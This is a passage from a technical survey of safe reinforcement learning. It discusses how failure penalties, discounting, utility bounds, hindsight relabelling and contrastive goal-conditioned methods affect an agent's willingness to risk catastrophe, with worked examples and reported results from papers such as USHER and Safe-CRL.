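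Other designers leave the reward undiscounted and charge the agent for every step. Suppose that each step on either of the two routes costs 1, that a failure on the risky route always happens on the first step, and that the designer adds a failure penalty D. The expected cost of the risky route is

$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (1 + D) = 9.55 + 0.05D,$$

and the safe route costs 20. The safe route wins once D exceeds 209, which is more than ten times the cost of walking the safe route.

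For a risk with probability p, the threshold is 10/p + 9, which is 1,009 for a 1% risk and just over 10 million for a one-in-a-million risk. A penalty that deters common failures can therefore be far too small to deter rare ones.

A reward for reaching the goal has the same effect as the penalty here, because every run ends in the goal or in failure. With a goal reward of 210 and no failure penalty, the agent would also take the safe route. So an agent that learns only from its goal can be as careful as a penalised one, as long as the goal reward is large compared with the step costs that taking the risk would save.

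Under discounting, raising the goal reward no longer changes the agent's choice, because it multiplies the value of both routes by the same factor. A failure penalty can change the choice because it lowers only the value of the risky route. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 is enough to make the agent take the 20-step route, wherever on the 10-step route the failures happen. In the gridworld at γ = 0.9, the agent takes the long route only if the penalty for lava is above about 1.14, so a penalty of 1 is slightly too small. The tie between goal-trained and penalty-trained agents in Chatterjee and colleagues' undiscounted setting therefore doesn't extend to most agents that people train.

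Step costs with no goal reward are worse still, because the agent can reduce its total step cost by failing quickly. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four states. The agent starts in $s_0$ and should reach the goal $s_3$ while avoiding the unsafe state $s_1$. Entering either $s_1$ or $s_3$ ends the run. Every move gives a reward of −1. From $s_0$, action $a_1$ leads to an intermediate state $s_2$ with probability 1 − p and to the unsafe state with probability p. Action $a_2$ reverses these probabilities. From $s_2$, both actions lead to the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise leave the agent there.

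With p = 0 there is no randomness, and $a_1$ takes the agent to the goal in two moves at a cost of 2. But $a_2$ takes it straight into the unsafe state at a cost of 1. The best policy is therefore to enter the unsafe state every time, although the agent could reach the goal with certainty. The agent gains nothing from reaching the goal except that the costs stop, and they stop sooner if it enters the unsafe state. If entering the unsafe state costs more than 2, the best policy is to take $a_1$ instead.

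### A price for missing the goal

Kolobov and colleagues examine planning when failure carries a finite penalty. In their example, someone remembers on the day of a concert that a favourite band is playing in another city. A business jet would almost certainly get them there in time. An ordinary airline is much cheaper, but they may miss a connection. Because missing the concert would lose them only the price of the ticket, Kolobov and colleagues think a rational agent would take the airline.

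The obvious rule is to charge D when the agent enters a dead end, and then stop. This has an odd consequence. Suppose that a state has only one action, which costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost from that state is

$$\varepsilon(D+1) + (1-\varepsilon)D = D + \varepsilon.$$

A state from which the agent can still reach the goal therefore looks worse than a dead end. Raising D doesn't fix this, because the difference is always ε.

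Kolobov and colleagues instead let the agent give up. Wherever the expected cost of carrying on is D or more, the agent pays D and the process stops. The cost of a state becomes

$$J(s) = \min\Big\{D,\ \min_a \Big[c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')J(s')\Big]\Big\},$$

where c(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s. This is equivalent to adding an action in every state that costs D and ends the task, so ordinary shortest-path algorithms can solve the problem.

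In the example with two routes, the agent gives up at the start if the penalty D is below about 10.05, takes the risky route if D is between 10.05 and 209, and takes the safe route if D is above 209. If giving up is harmless, the probability of catastrophe therefore rises from 0 to 5% and then returns to 0 as D grows. Without the safe route, the agent would take the risky one at any D above 10.05. A larger penalty can make this agent more dangerous because it receives the same penalty for giving up as for a disaster.

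Kolobov and colleagues prove that when D is above some finite threshold, the best policies are exactly those that their rule for the Everest climbers picks, which maximises goal probability first and uses cost to break ties. Below the threshold, there is no guarantee about goal probability. In their example, one action costs 1 and leads to the goal or a dead end with equal probability, while another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. If D is 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so an agent that minimises expected cost may choose either. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D, but they think a suitable value is usually easy to guess by inspecting the problem.

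### Sizing the penalty to the environment

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried to find a formula for the penalty instead of guessing it. They wanted a penalty that makes every optimal policy safe, whatever the rewards for the task itself. They call a policy safe if, from every state, it has the lowest probability of an unsafe ending among the policies that are certain to end eventually. This rules out stalling, which already has a total reward of minus infinity in their model.

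Their answer uses two properties of the environment. The diameter δ is the longest expected time before a run ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually end. The controllability κ measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of different policies, take the state in which their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and record that difference. κ is the smallest difference recorded. If ordinary rewards lie between $R_{min}$ and $R_{max}$, the "Minmax penalty" is a reward of

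$$\bar R = \min\left\{R_{min},\ (R_{min} - R_{max})\,\frac{\delta}{\kappa}\right\}.$$

By behaving less safely, an agent can gain at most about $(R_{max} - R_{min})\delta$ in rewards along the way, but it raises its probability of an unsafe ending by at least κ in some state. The penalty must therefore be large enough that κ times the penalty exceeds the gain.

The paper's main theorem has two parts. If the reward for unsafe states is below $\bar R$, every optimal policy is safe. If it is above $\bar R$, every optimal policy is unsafe, whatever the task rewards are. The second part would be a problem for goal-directed training, because it implies that no agent in such an environment could learn the safest policy without a penalty at least that large.

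But the second part is false, as the paper's own four-state example shows. With p = 0.25, the diameter is 2, the controllability is 0.5, and rewards range from −1 to 0 (the reward once the run is over), so $\bar R$ is −4. If entering the unsafe state has a reward of −3 instead, $a_1$ has an expected return of −2.5 and $a_2$ of −2.83, so the best action is $a_1$, which is also the safest. Any reward below about −2.33 gives the same result. The Minmax penalty is large enough for every task with rewards in the given range, but a particular task may need a much smaller penalty, or none.

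Later versions make weaker claims. In a poster also titled *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that works for all task rewards, and use diameter and controllability only to bound it from below and above. They also report that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for large environments.

The definition of controllability is also a problem, because many pairs of policies are equally safe. In the lava gridworld, an agent in the top right corner can move down or push against the right-hand wall until it slips down. Two policies that differ only in this choice have the same chance of ending in the lava from every cell, so κ is 0 and the formula gives no finite penalty. The four-state example avoids this problem only because the paper ignores the choice between two identical actions in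 $s_2$.

The practical algorithm sets the penalty without computing κ. During training, it tracks the lowest and highest rewards the agent has seen and the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with the lowest value minus the highest value, or with the lowest reward if that is lower. In a random environment, accidents lower the value estimates, which makes the penalty larger, and this feedback has no built-in limit. For example, when a car is too close to a wall to stop, failure is certain, so the value of that state falls to the current penalty. Subtracting the highest value from it gives the next penalty, so if the highest value is positive, the penalty can keep growing for as long as training continues.

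*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the same rule in which the penalty is the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values. This version works with any base algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

The 2023 experiments began with a small grid containing a wall and one lava cell. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step, and a random action replaced its choice with probability 0.25. The researchers tested fixed penalties for entering the lava, ranging from 0 to 5. Small penalties produced unsafe policies whose episodes ended early, while large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew as the researchers made the environment more random.

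The harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. A robot had to reach a goal on a plane with hazards, and it earned extra reward for moving towards the goal. The researchers changed the task so that hitting a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. They compared a standard algorithm called TRPO, two algorithms that limit expected cost, and TRPO with the learned penalty. The *ROSARL* preprint reports that standard TRPO and the two constrained algorithms earned high returns by taking short, risky paths that often ended in a collision, even though the constrained algorithms had a cost limit of zero. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered returns.

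This is evidence that the size of a penalty matters, but not that goal-directed training is unsafe without one. All the agents received some penalty, and they earned reward for moving towards the goal even in runs that later failed. The advantage also depended on collisions ending the episode. In the original version of the task, where the robot can drive on after hitting a hazard, the learned penalty still led to fewer violations during training, but the agent struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards.

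### When a larger penalty does no harm

In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), Massiani, Heim and colleagues reach a cleaner result by studying systems without randomness. They start from the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one way of acting avoids failure forever. A car too close to a wall to stop is outside the kernel even before it crashes. A controller that only checks whether its next step causes failure may drive into such a state.

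The ideal controller earns the highest return among those that never leave the kernel. Massiani and colleagues prove that a designer can always get this controller by subtracting some finite penalty from the reward on failure, and that any larger penalty also works.

A worst-case calculation shows why a finite penalty can work and what determines its size. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. A reckless agent earns 1 on every step until it fails after H steps, while a safe agent earns 0 forever. For the safe agent to come out ahead, the penalty must exceed

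$$\frac{\gamma^{-H} - 1}{1 - \gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99, the required penalty is about 11 if failure comes after 10 steps, 173 after 100 steps, and 15,000 after 500 steps. It grows rapidly because discounting shrinks the penalty more the later failure comes. A finite penalty is enough as long as there is a limit on how many steps can pass before an unavoidable failure. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), which concerns learning from recorded data, uses the same quantities, the number of steps until failure and the range of rewards on the way, to calculate how low the estimated value of an unsafe action must be to fall below that of every safe action.

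If nothing is random and the goal is reachable, an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal needs no penalty to avoid an absorbing catastrophe. Some route reaches the goal with certainty and has a positive value, while any route that fails first is worth 0, so the best policy never enters the catastrophe, whatever γ is. This is probably the strongest case for goal-directed training, but a designer can easily undo it. In the four-state example, penalizing each step without rewarding the goal makes the unsafe ending attractive even without randomness.

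Larger penalties are harmless in these systems because an agent that never fails never incurs them. With randomness, an agent that seeks the goal may be unable to avoid them entirely. In the gridworld without discounting, the long route is worth 0.99 − 0.01D when lava carries a penalty of D. Once D exceeds 99, this is negative, and the agent does better to push against the left wall forever. With γ = 0.9, it takes the short route for penalties below about 1.14, the long route up to about 89, and neither route beyond that. An agent that stays put might satisfy a designer who only wanted to prevent catastrophe, but it would be useless because it never reaches the goal.

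Very large penalties also cause problems in training, even where the theory allows them. Massiani and colleagues warn that they can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble, and suggest using the smallest penalty that is large enough. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) reports a penalty found by trial and error. For agents running a simulated chemical plant, the researchers started at 100 and kept doubling the penalty until the rate of safe behaviour began to fall, and settled on 25,600.

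A penalty can also keep an agent from doing the task at all. In a controlled test in *RLVP* (2026), agents trained on a penalty with no reward for the outcome had a success rate of zero in every training run, because they had learned to avoid the penalty by doing nothing useful. The paper recommends keeping the outcome reward as the main signal and using the penalty only to influence how the agent achieves the outcome.

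### Whether a small risk can be worth a large saving

Freire and Delgado argue that the risky choice produced by discounting or step costs is often right, although it has looked like a mistake so far. In their example, a person who wants to cross a river can walk 10,000 metres to a bridge and cross safely, or swim across sooner and risk going over a waterfall. The danger is smaller the farther upstream the person starts swimming. An agent that maximises its probability of reaching the goal always walks to the bridge, even if swimming from a point just short of it would be almost perfectly safe.

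Otsubo similarly complains about excessive caution, and Freire and Delgado prove that the extra cost can be arbitrarily large and the gain in goal probability arbitrarily small. They think few real decision-makers want this. They are also dissatisfied with penalties because, as with γ, any fixed penalty is too small for some problem.

Their alternative comes from expected utility theory, in which an agent assigns a number to each outcome and maximises the average. If a run has a total cost of c, its utility is

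$$U = u(c) + K_g \quad \text{if the agent reaches the goal, and} \quad U = u(c) \quad \text{if it doesn't.}$$

The function u decreases as the cost rises but stays between fixed limits $U_{min}$ and $U_{max}$, so no reduction in cost can raise u by more than $U_{max} - U_{min}$. If $K_g$ is greater than this difference, the agent prefers any run that reaches the goal to any run that doesn't. It may still choose a low-cost policy that usually reaches the goal over a high-cost one that always does.

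$K_g$ limits how far the gambling can go. Suppose that one policy reaches the goal with probability P and another with a smaller probability P′. The agent can prefer the second only if

$$\frac{P'}{P} > \frac{K_g}{U_{max} - U_{min} + K_g}.$$

If $U_{max} - U_{min}$ is 1 and $K_g$ is above 89, for example, the agent will never accept a fall in goal probability from 0.90 to 0.89, whatever it saves. Unlike with a fixed penalty or discount factor, this guarantee holds in every environment. When catastrophes are absorbing, it also limits their probability. With $K_g$ = 19, the agent keeps at least 95% of the best achievable goal probability, so if some route is certain to reach the goal, the agent's probability of catastrophe is at most 5%.

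Freire and Delgado used a river grid of 5 by 100 cells with a bridge at the far end. Crossing by the bridge took 201 steps and always succeeded. At each step in the water, the current carried the swimmer towards the waterfall with probability 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The utility function was $u(c) = e^{-0.1c}$, and the values tested for $K_g$ included 1. With $K_g$ = 1, the agent walked to the bridge only when the current was strongest. In the two weaker currents it swam, and its probability of reaching the goal was still above 0.96. An agent with the same utility function and $K_g$ = 1 would choose the 10-step route with the 5% risk over the safe 20-step route, and $K_g$ would have to exceed about 4.3 to reverse the choice.

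This seems reasonable for a parcel that might arrive late, but much less so for a swimmer who might drown. The model treats both cases the same way because its only outcomes are reaching the goal and not reaching it. An agent that stays on the bank forever and an agent that goes over the waterfall both fail to receive $K_g$, and both get the lowest value of u if costs keep accumulating. The most the agent can lose is therefore the value of its goal plus the value of its time, which have little to do with how much the people nearby lose if a chemical plant explodes.

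The model also evaluates one crossing at a time. A 4% risk may look acceptable for a single trip, but someone who took it every day would have about a 98% chance of going over the waterfall within 100 days. Drowning on the first day also means losing all the later crossings, and a utility function for one trip leaves out that loss.

A designer could address these problems within expected utility by giving catastrophe its own penalty, separate from the one for missing the goal. If a disaster were as bad as a million wasted steps, saving ten steps would justify a risk of at most 1 in 100,000. Refusing every such trade would be hard to defend, since people make similar ones every day when they cross roads. But an agent can apply this limit only if its estimates distinguish a risk of 1 in 100,000 from a risk of 1 in 1,000, and it will rarely have seen enough failures to do that.

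## How learning from reached goals can hide the risk of failure

An agent can only weigh risks that appear in its estimates, which it has to make from its own runs. Early in training, hardly any runs reach the goal, so many goal-conditioned methods learn from whatever states the agent did reach. This greatly speeds up training. But an agent that fails never reaches the states that would have come next, so a method that learns only from reached states can easily miss the risk of failure.

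### Learning from missed goals

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the main technique, hindsight relabelling, with the example of a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. An ordinary algorithm learns almost nothing from this miss, although the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Hindsight relabelling treats the shot as a success at the goal of hitting a net in that position.

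The agent picks a goal, acts, and stores every step of the run with that goal. It then stores extra copies of each step with a different goal, usually a state it reached later in the same run, and recalculates the reward for that goal. An ordinary learning algorithm trains on the originals and the copies to estimate the Q-value, which is the expected discounted return from taking an action in a state and then following the policy towards a given goal.

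In one test, the agent had to turn a string of bits into a target string by flipping one bit at a time. A standard algorithm could solve this for strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that another standard algorithm solved none of three simulated robot-arm tasks without relabelling, and solved all three almost perfectly with it.

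They also kept the original goal in the data, so a run that missed its goal still counted as a miss. A simpler method, goal-conditioned supervised learning, drops the original goal and trains the policy to imitate each relabelled run as if an expert had performed it. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, object that such an agent cannot learn that its actions were bad for the goal it was pursuing. They add a term to the training loss that lowers an action's estimated chance of success if the run ended far from the original goal. This term applies to every kind of miss, not just catastrophes.

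### How relabelling hides bad luck

*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that relabelling gives correct values if the environment is deterministic and the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. An agent can't reach other goals from an absorbing catastrophe, so the proof doesn't cover the environments that matter most here.

Randomness causes a more serious problem, which *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) calls survivorship bias. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut to its goal across a square that disables it 75% of the time. If the robot gets across, it reaches the goal, so relabelling can pick the goal from the later states in the run. If the square disables the robot, the goal never appears in the rest of the run. Every copy that relabelling assigns to this goal therefore comes from a successful crossing.

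The effect can be large even if the original goals stay in the data. Schramm and colleagues relabelled eight of every nine steps. Suppose 900 replayed steps onto the dangerous square all come from runs aimed at the same goal. At that rate, 100 steps keep the goal, and 25 of them are lucky. The other 800 include 200 lucky crossings. If the robot spends half of the rest of each lucky run at the goal, about 100 of these 200 steps are relabelled with that goal. The data for this goal then contain 125 successes in 200 attempts, an apparent success rate of 62.5% when the true rate is 25%.

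In general, if s′ is the state that follows action a in state s, the relabelled data for goal g contain s′ with probability

$$P(s' \mid s, a, g) = \frac{P(g \mid s')}{P(g \mid s, a)}\, P(s' \mid s, a),$$

where $P(g \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that relabelling picks g. States from which the agent is likely to reach g appear too often, and dead ends never appear at all. The error resembles hindsight bias in people, who overrate how likely an event was once they know that it happened, and *ARCHER* (2018) makes this comparison.

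Schramm and colleagues tested a small grid with a short route past such a square and a longer, safe one. Ordinary Q-learning learned the safe route, while the agent with relabelling took the risky one. The relabelling agent did so because it misjudged the odds, not because of the low discount factor of 0.825, which Q-learning also used.

*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* describes an extreme case, an environment with a "freeze" action that moves the agent to a random place and leaves it stuck there for the rest of the episode. Relabelling treats wherever the agent lands as a goal, so freezing looks like a good way to reach any goal. When Schramm and colleagues tested relabelling in this environment, the agent learned to freeze every time. In another environment they tested, a simulated car learned to run a red light.

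The paper's correction, USHER, learns how likely relabelling is to pick each goal and uses this to reverse the ratio in the formula. In the shortcut example, a relabelled lucky crossing would count about a quarter as much as before. USHER also mixes in goals drawn at random from all possible goals, so unlucky steps appear in the data too.

With USHER, the agent took the safe route in the grid and the car waited at the light. A simulated robot throwing a ball, with a 50% chance of wind, hit its target 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with ordinary relabelling. A physical wheeled robot reached its goal in 6 out of 10 attempts with USHER and 4 out of 10 with ordinary relabelling, too few attempts to show much. In simulation the difference was much clearer, with success rates of nearly 100% and about 50%. When an obstacle blocked the shorter path, the robot with ordinary relabelling kept driving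 into it, while the one with USHER hit it once and went round.

USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. Extreme weights make training noisy, and Schramm and colleagues got the best performance by limiting the weights to between about 0.77 and 1.3. This probably leaves some bias in place, because fully correcting the shortcut example requires a weight of about 0.25.

In continuous spaces the bias arises less directly. A relabelled goal almost never exactly matches the goal the agent was pursuing, and Schramm and colleagues prove that when they differ, the training target for the pursued goal is correct. But a neural network generalises from nearby relabelled goals, so their bias can still affect its estimates.

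### Contrastive reinforcement learning

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) turned relabelling into a complete learning algorithm that needs no reward signal. At each training step, the algorithm takes a state s and an action a from a stored run and draws a number of steps h with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{h-1}$, which favours the near future. The state the agent reached h steps later in the same run is a positive example, and states from other runs are negative examples. A network called the critic learns to score the positive example higher than the negative ones, and the policy learns to choose the action with the highest score for the current goal.

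With enough data, the score converges to

$$f^*(s, a, g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s, a)}{p(g)},$$

where $p(g \mid s, a)$ is the probability (or the density, in continuous spaces) that a future state drawn in this way is g, and $p(g)$ measures how common g is in the data as a whole. Since $p(g)$ doesn't depend on the action, the policy can ignore it. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that $p(g \mid s, a)$ equals the Q-value for a reward of $1-\gamma$ on every step that the agent spends at the goal. It is the share of the agent's discounted future that it spends there.

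This objective, unlike a single reward on arrival, gives the agent a reason to stay safe after reaching the goal, because it would lose all its later rewards there if it failed.

However, the proof assumes that runs never end, and in many robot tasks a fall or a collision ends them.

### The missing survival mass

Li and colleagues analyzed this case. If failure ends a run after 10 steps and γ = 0.99, 90% of the draws of h fall past the end of the run. In the true goal value, these draws count as time away from the goal, but the usual implementation draws only from the steps before the failure, as if they made up the whole future.

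The missing quantity is the survival mass, the probability that a future moment, drawn with discounted weights, comes before failure. If T is the number of steps until failure, then

$$Z(s, a) = \sum_{h=1}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\gamma^{h-1} P(T > h \mid s, a).$$

A single run with L valid steps has a survival mass of $1-\gamma^L$. The true goal value is the product

$$Q_g(s, a) = Z(s, a)\,\bar\mu(g \mid s, a),$$

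where $\bar\mu$ is the distribution of future goals among the moments before failure, normalised so that it adds up to 1. Standard contrastive learning omits Z. For a single run, this inflates the goal value by a factor of 1/Z.

| Valid steps before failure | Survival mass at γ = 0.99 | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.096 | 10.5 times |
| 50 | 0.395 | 2.5 times |
| 100 | 0.634 | 1.6 times |
| 500 | 0.993 | 1.01 times |

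The error can make a robot choose the worse option. Suppose it can either dash to the goal in 10 steps, stay there for five, and then fall, or walk carefully for 150 steps and then stay at the goal permanently. The true values are 0.044 for the dash and 0.221 for the walk, so walking is about five times better. The standard estimate is correct for the walk but gives 0.317 for the dash, so the robot chooses the dash.

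The exact goal value therefore accounts for failure even without an explicit penalty, but a common way of estimating that value leaves failure out. Li and colleagues describe two harmful results. The first is catastrophic failure bootstrapping. Early in training, a two-legged agent falls constantly, so its stored data consist mostly of short runs that end in a fall. Training treats the moments before each fall as successful arrivals, which reinforces the actions that led there and produces more such runs. The second is unsustainable goal reaching, in which the agent reaches the goal in a way that makes it fail soon afterwards. For example, a four-legged robot (the "ant") arrives so fast that it overshoots into a wall.

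Li and colleagues' method, Safe-CRL, makes two corrections. The first is to the critic. Suppose an action leads to a 10-step run half the time and a 500-step run the other half. The standard method weights the two runs equally, although the short one should get only about 9% of the weight. Safe-CRL corrects this by multiplying each example's training loss by the run's survival mass.

The critic's scores still describe a distribution that adds up to 1, so they cannot show that one action is likely to end the run much sooner than another. Safe-CRL therefore trains a small additional network to predict Z. For each stored step, the method draws a future moment and records whether the run had failed by then. The policy maximises the critic's score plus log Z. The weight on log Z is exactly 1 because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

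This gives the agent a reason to avoid failure without anyone choosing the size of a penalty, but someone still has to decide what counts as failure. In these experiments, entering a marked hazard region ended the run, even though the hazards had no physical effect on the robot, while touching a maze wall did not.

### How much the correction helps

Li and colleagues compared Safe-CRL with Scaling-CRL, a version of contrastive reinforcement learning that uses very deep networks. They ran both on 12 simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. In two tasks, a simple vehicle had to reach a series of goals while avoiding obstacles or hazards. In the other ten, an ant or a humanoid robot had to reach a goal without falling, and in some of these tasks it also had to avoid a hazard region. To make failures more common, they made the ground slippery and weakened the humanoid's joints.

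Safe-CRL had a higher average time at goal and average survival time in all 12 tasks. The table gives results for seven of them, with Scaling-CRL first in each cell and Safe-CRL second. Times are in steps, out of 1,000, and goal coverage is the share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal at least once.

| Task | Time at goal | Survival time | Goal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Goal | 22.2 → 266.4 | 145.7 → 386.3 | 60.9% → 78.5% |
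| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8.2 → 474.1 | 111.8 → 646.5 | 30.8% → 66.7% |
| Ant Goal | 276.8 → 684.0 | 422.1 → 910.8 | 87.2% → 81.0% |
| Ant H-Maze | 390.6 → 413.0 | 586.6 → 795.6 | 58.3% → 54.0% |
| Ant Cross Maze | 215.6 → 314.5 | 425.6 → 785.2 | 56.1% → 46.0% |
| Ant Big Maze | 122.1 → 370.5 | 300.2 → 768.4 | 62.4% → 51.8% |
| Ant Big Pitfall | 116.8 → 452.0 | 294.9 → 821.1 | 72.9% → 62.7% |

The correction lowered goal coverage, or how often agents reached the goal, in the five ant tasks shown and raised it in the other seven tasks. The uncorrected agents reached the goal more often in those five tasks but didn't stay there as long. In Ant Big Maze, episodes that reached the goal spent an average of about 196 steps there with Scaling-CRL and 715 with Safe-CRL. This resembles the choice between delivery policies A and B, where the policy that arrives more often also fails more often.

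Average survival time sets a minimum for the probability of failure. A failed episode can lose at most 1,000 steps, so an average of 422 steps on Ant Goal means that at least 58% of the uncorrected agent's episodes ended in failure. For Safe-CRL the minimum is 9%, but the true figure could be much higher, since a robot that fell near the end of every episode could also average 911 steps. The correction made these agents much safer, but many were still far from safe. On Humanoid Goal, at least 61% of episodes ended in a fall with Safe-CRL.

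Nearly all of the gain came from adding log Z to the policy's objective. In a smaller test on Humanoid Goal, with 16-layer networks and three seeds, the agent spent 13.8 steps at the goal with neither correction, 28.3 with only the reweighted critic, 288.7 with only log Z, and 297.0 with both. Deeper networks did not make up for the lack of these corrections, as Safe-CRL with eight layers did at least as well as Scaling-CRL with 64 in the ten ant and humanoid tasks.

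Another test supports the explanation more directly. If the bias comes from ignoring what the agent loses by failing, the correction should help more when the agent still has something to do after reaching its goal. In the two vehicle tasks, a new goal normally appeared as soon as the vehicle reached the old one, and Safe-CRL increased survival time by 13.8% and 18.3%. With a single fixed goal, the increases were only 5.0% and 2.2%.

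Safe-CRL covers only failures that end the run. It also counts a run that reaches the time limit as having survived, even when the sampled moment lies beyond that limit, so it can overestimate the survival mass. Exploration remained uneven, and success rates sometimes differed between goals in geometrically similar places. Li and colleagues didn't compare Safe-CRL with an agent trained on a failure penalty, so the results don't show which would be safer.

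### Requiring the agent to stay

*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) presents another way to learn from relabelled goals. Its critic predicts how long the agent will take to arrive. For each future step, it estimates the probability of reaching the goal at that step, given that the agent hasn't reached it before. If $T_g$ is the arrival time, the value of an action is

$$Q_g(s, a) = -\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(T_g > t),$$

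which is minus the discounted time spent waiting for the goal. An agent that fails on the way never arrives, so it gets the worst possible value. But in this basic form, nothing that happens after arrival has any effect on the value.

With 32-layer networks, the humanoid reached the goal in every episode, but it lunged at full speed, fell on arrival, and spent almost no time there. This policy looks perfectly safe if it is measured only up to arrival. The ant also arrived too fast, but it could turn round and walk back, and it spent more than 800 of its 1,000 steps at the goal.

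The remedy is to count the goal as reached only when the agent stays there for k steps in a row (the dwell time). With k = 32, the humanoid slowed down as it approached and spent nearly 600 steps at the goal. In a separate test with 16-layer networks, the estimated probability that the agent was outside the goal region after meeting this requirement stayed near 1 for k up to 8, then fell to about 0.75 at k = 16 and 0.43 at k = 32. For a robot arm pushing a cube, k = 4 was enough to lower this probability to about 0.30, because a cube tends to stay where the arm leaves it.

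A dwell requirement is only a partial safeguard, since a robot that stands at the goal for 32 steps and then falls has still met it. *ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) extends the method by also predicting the probability that the agent will be at the goal at each future step, with this probability set to zero after a fall. Without this prediction, the humanoid still reached the goal in 98% of episodes but lost an average of 426 steps per episode after falls, compared with 106 for the full method.

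Bohlinger and Peters also found that a learned distance to the goal can fail to reflect the risk of failure. If two actions both take 200 steps when they succeed, but one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, a critic that learns only from successful attempts assigns both the same distance. Agents that chose actions by this distance learned almost nothing in the three environments tested.

### Failures that the exact value discounts

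An agent that estimates the goal value perfectly can still accept a high probability of catastrophe, because the value measures discounted time at the goal. Suppose an agent runs a 0.1% risk of failure on every step. Over 1,000 steps, it fails with a probability of 63%. With γ = 0.99, however, its survival mass (the discounted share of time before failure) is 0.91, so it will accept this risk if that increases the share of its surviving time spent at the goal by more than about 10%. With γ = 0.999, the survival mass falls to 0.50, and the agent will accept the same risk only if that roughly doubles the share.

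A designer who wants more caution without changing γ can give log Z a larger weight. A weight of 5 in effect raises the survival mass to the fifth power, which turns 0.91 into 0.62. When Li and colleagues tried weights of 0.2, 1 and 5, larger weights generally increased survival time, while the effect on reaching the goal varied between tasks. But with any weight other than 1, the agent no longer maximises the exact goal value, and the designer has to choose how much extra weight to give safety, just as with a failure penalty.

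## Catastrophes during training and exploration

The bound on catastrophe applies to one policy at a time. Training produces a long series of policies, and the early ones rarely reach the goal, so the bound barely limits how often they enter catastrophic states. An agent may enter such states thousands of times during training even if its final policy never does. If the agent is a physical robot, any of those failures could break it.

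In the lava gridworld, an agent that moves at random reaches the goal in about 9% of runs and enters the lava in the rest, so on average it enters the lava about ten times before it first reaches the goal. If the goal gives the only reward, an ordinary Q-learning agent whose estimates start at 0 learns nothing from those failures, because every action, including stepping into the lava, keeps an estimated value of 0 until the first success. With a penalty for lava, the estimate for a fatal move drops the first time the agent makes it. A penalty-trained agent therefore has an advantage over a goal-trained one during training, even if both end up with the same policy.

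A penalty doesn't prevent the first failure, though. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of why no algorithm can. An agent has two actions, a and b. In one environment, a earns a reward of 1 every time, while b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In another, the actions are swapped. If an agent that can't tell the environments apart chooses b first with probability q, its chance of immediate ruin is q where b is fatal and 1 − q where a is fatal, so it is at least 50% in one of them. Having the safe action lead to a goal doesn't help, because the agent doesn't know which action that is and would need to learn it from something other than its own trials.

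### Why unexplored danger can look like the goal

Some goal-seeking agents are drawn to states they haven't visited, including dangerous ones. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu et al., 2025) examines why agents trained with single-goal contrastive learning explore effectively without rewards or intermediate goals. In this method, the agent pursues the same goal in every run.

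The critic represents each state s as a vector ψ(s) of length 1. The similarity between a state and the goal g is the product $\psi(s)^\top\psi(g)$, which is 1 if the two vectors are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\psi(s_t)^\top\psi(g)\right],$$

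assuming that training has matched the vector for each action to the average vector of the states that follow it. The agent thus behaves as if it earned a reward on every step for being somewhere that looks like the goal.

At the start of training, all states have nearly the same vector, so every state looks like the goal. The critic then learns to tell visited states apart. The part their vectors share doesn't help with this, and because the vectors have a fixed length, it leaves less room for the differences. Training therefore removes the shared part, which is the part that resembles the goal. In a simplified model of a region without the goal, Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the similarity of visited states to the goal falls to 0. As a result, the agent stops going to places it has searched and tries others. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful path become more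 similar to the goal, and the agent keeps to that path.

Their experiments fit this account. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the states the agent visited more often tended to look less like the goal until the agent first solved the puzzle, and more like the goal afterwards. In a maze with four rooms, the researchers gave a patch of one room the same vector as the goal. The agent visited that room far more often, and frequently detoured into the patch even on runs that reached the real goal.

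This mechanism does not distinguish an unexplored corridor from an unexplored pit, because both look like the goal until the agent has visited them. Bastankhah and colleagues compare the method to R-MAX, a classic algorithm that assumes an unfamiliar state gives the highest possible reward until visits show otherwise. In the gridworld, the lava is right beside the start, so an agent with this assumption could easily walk into it on its first move.

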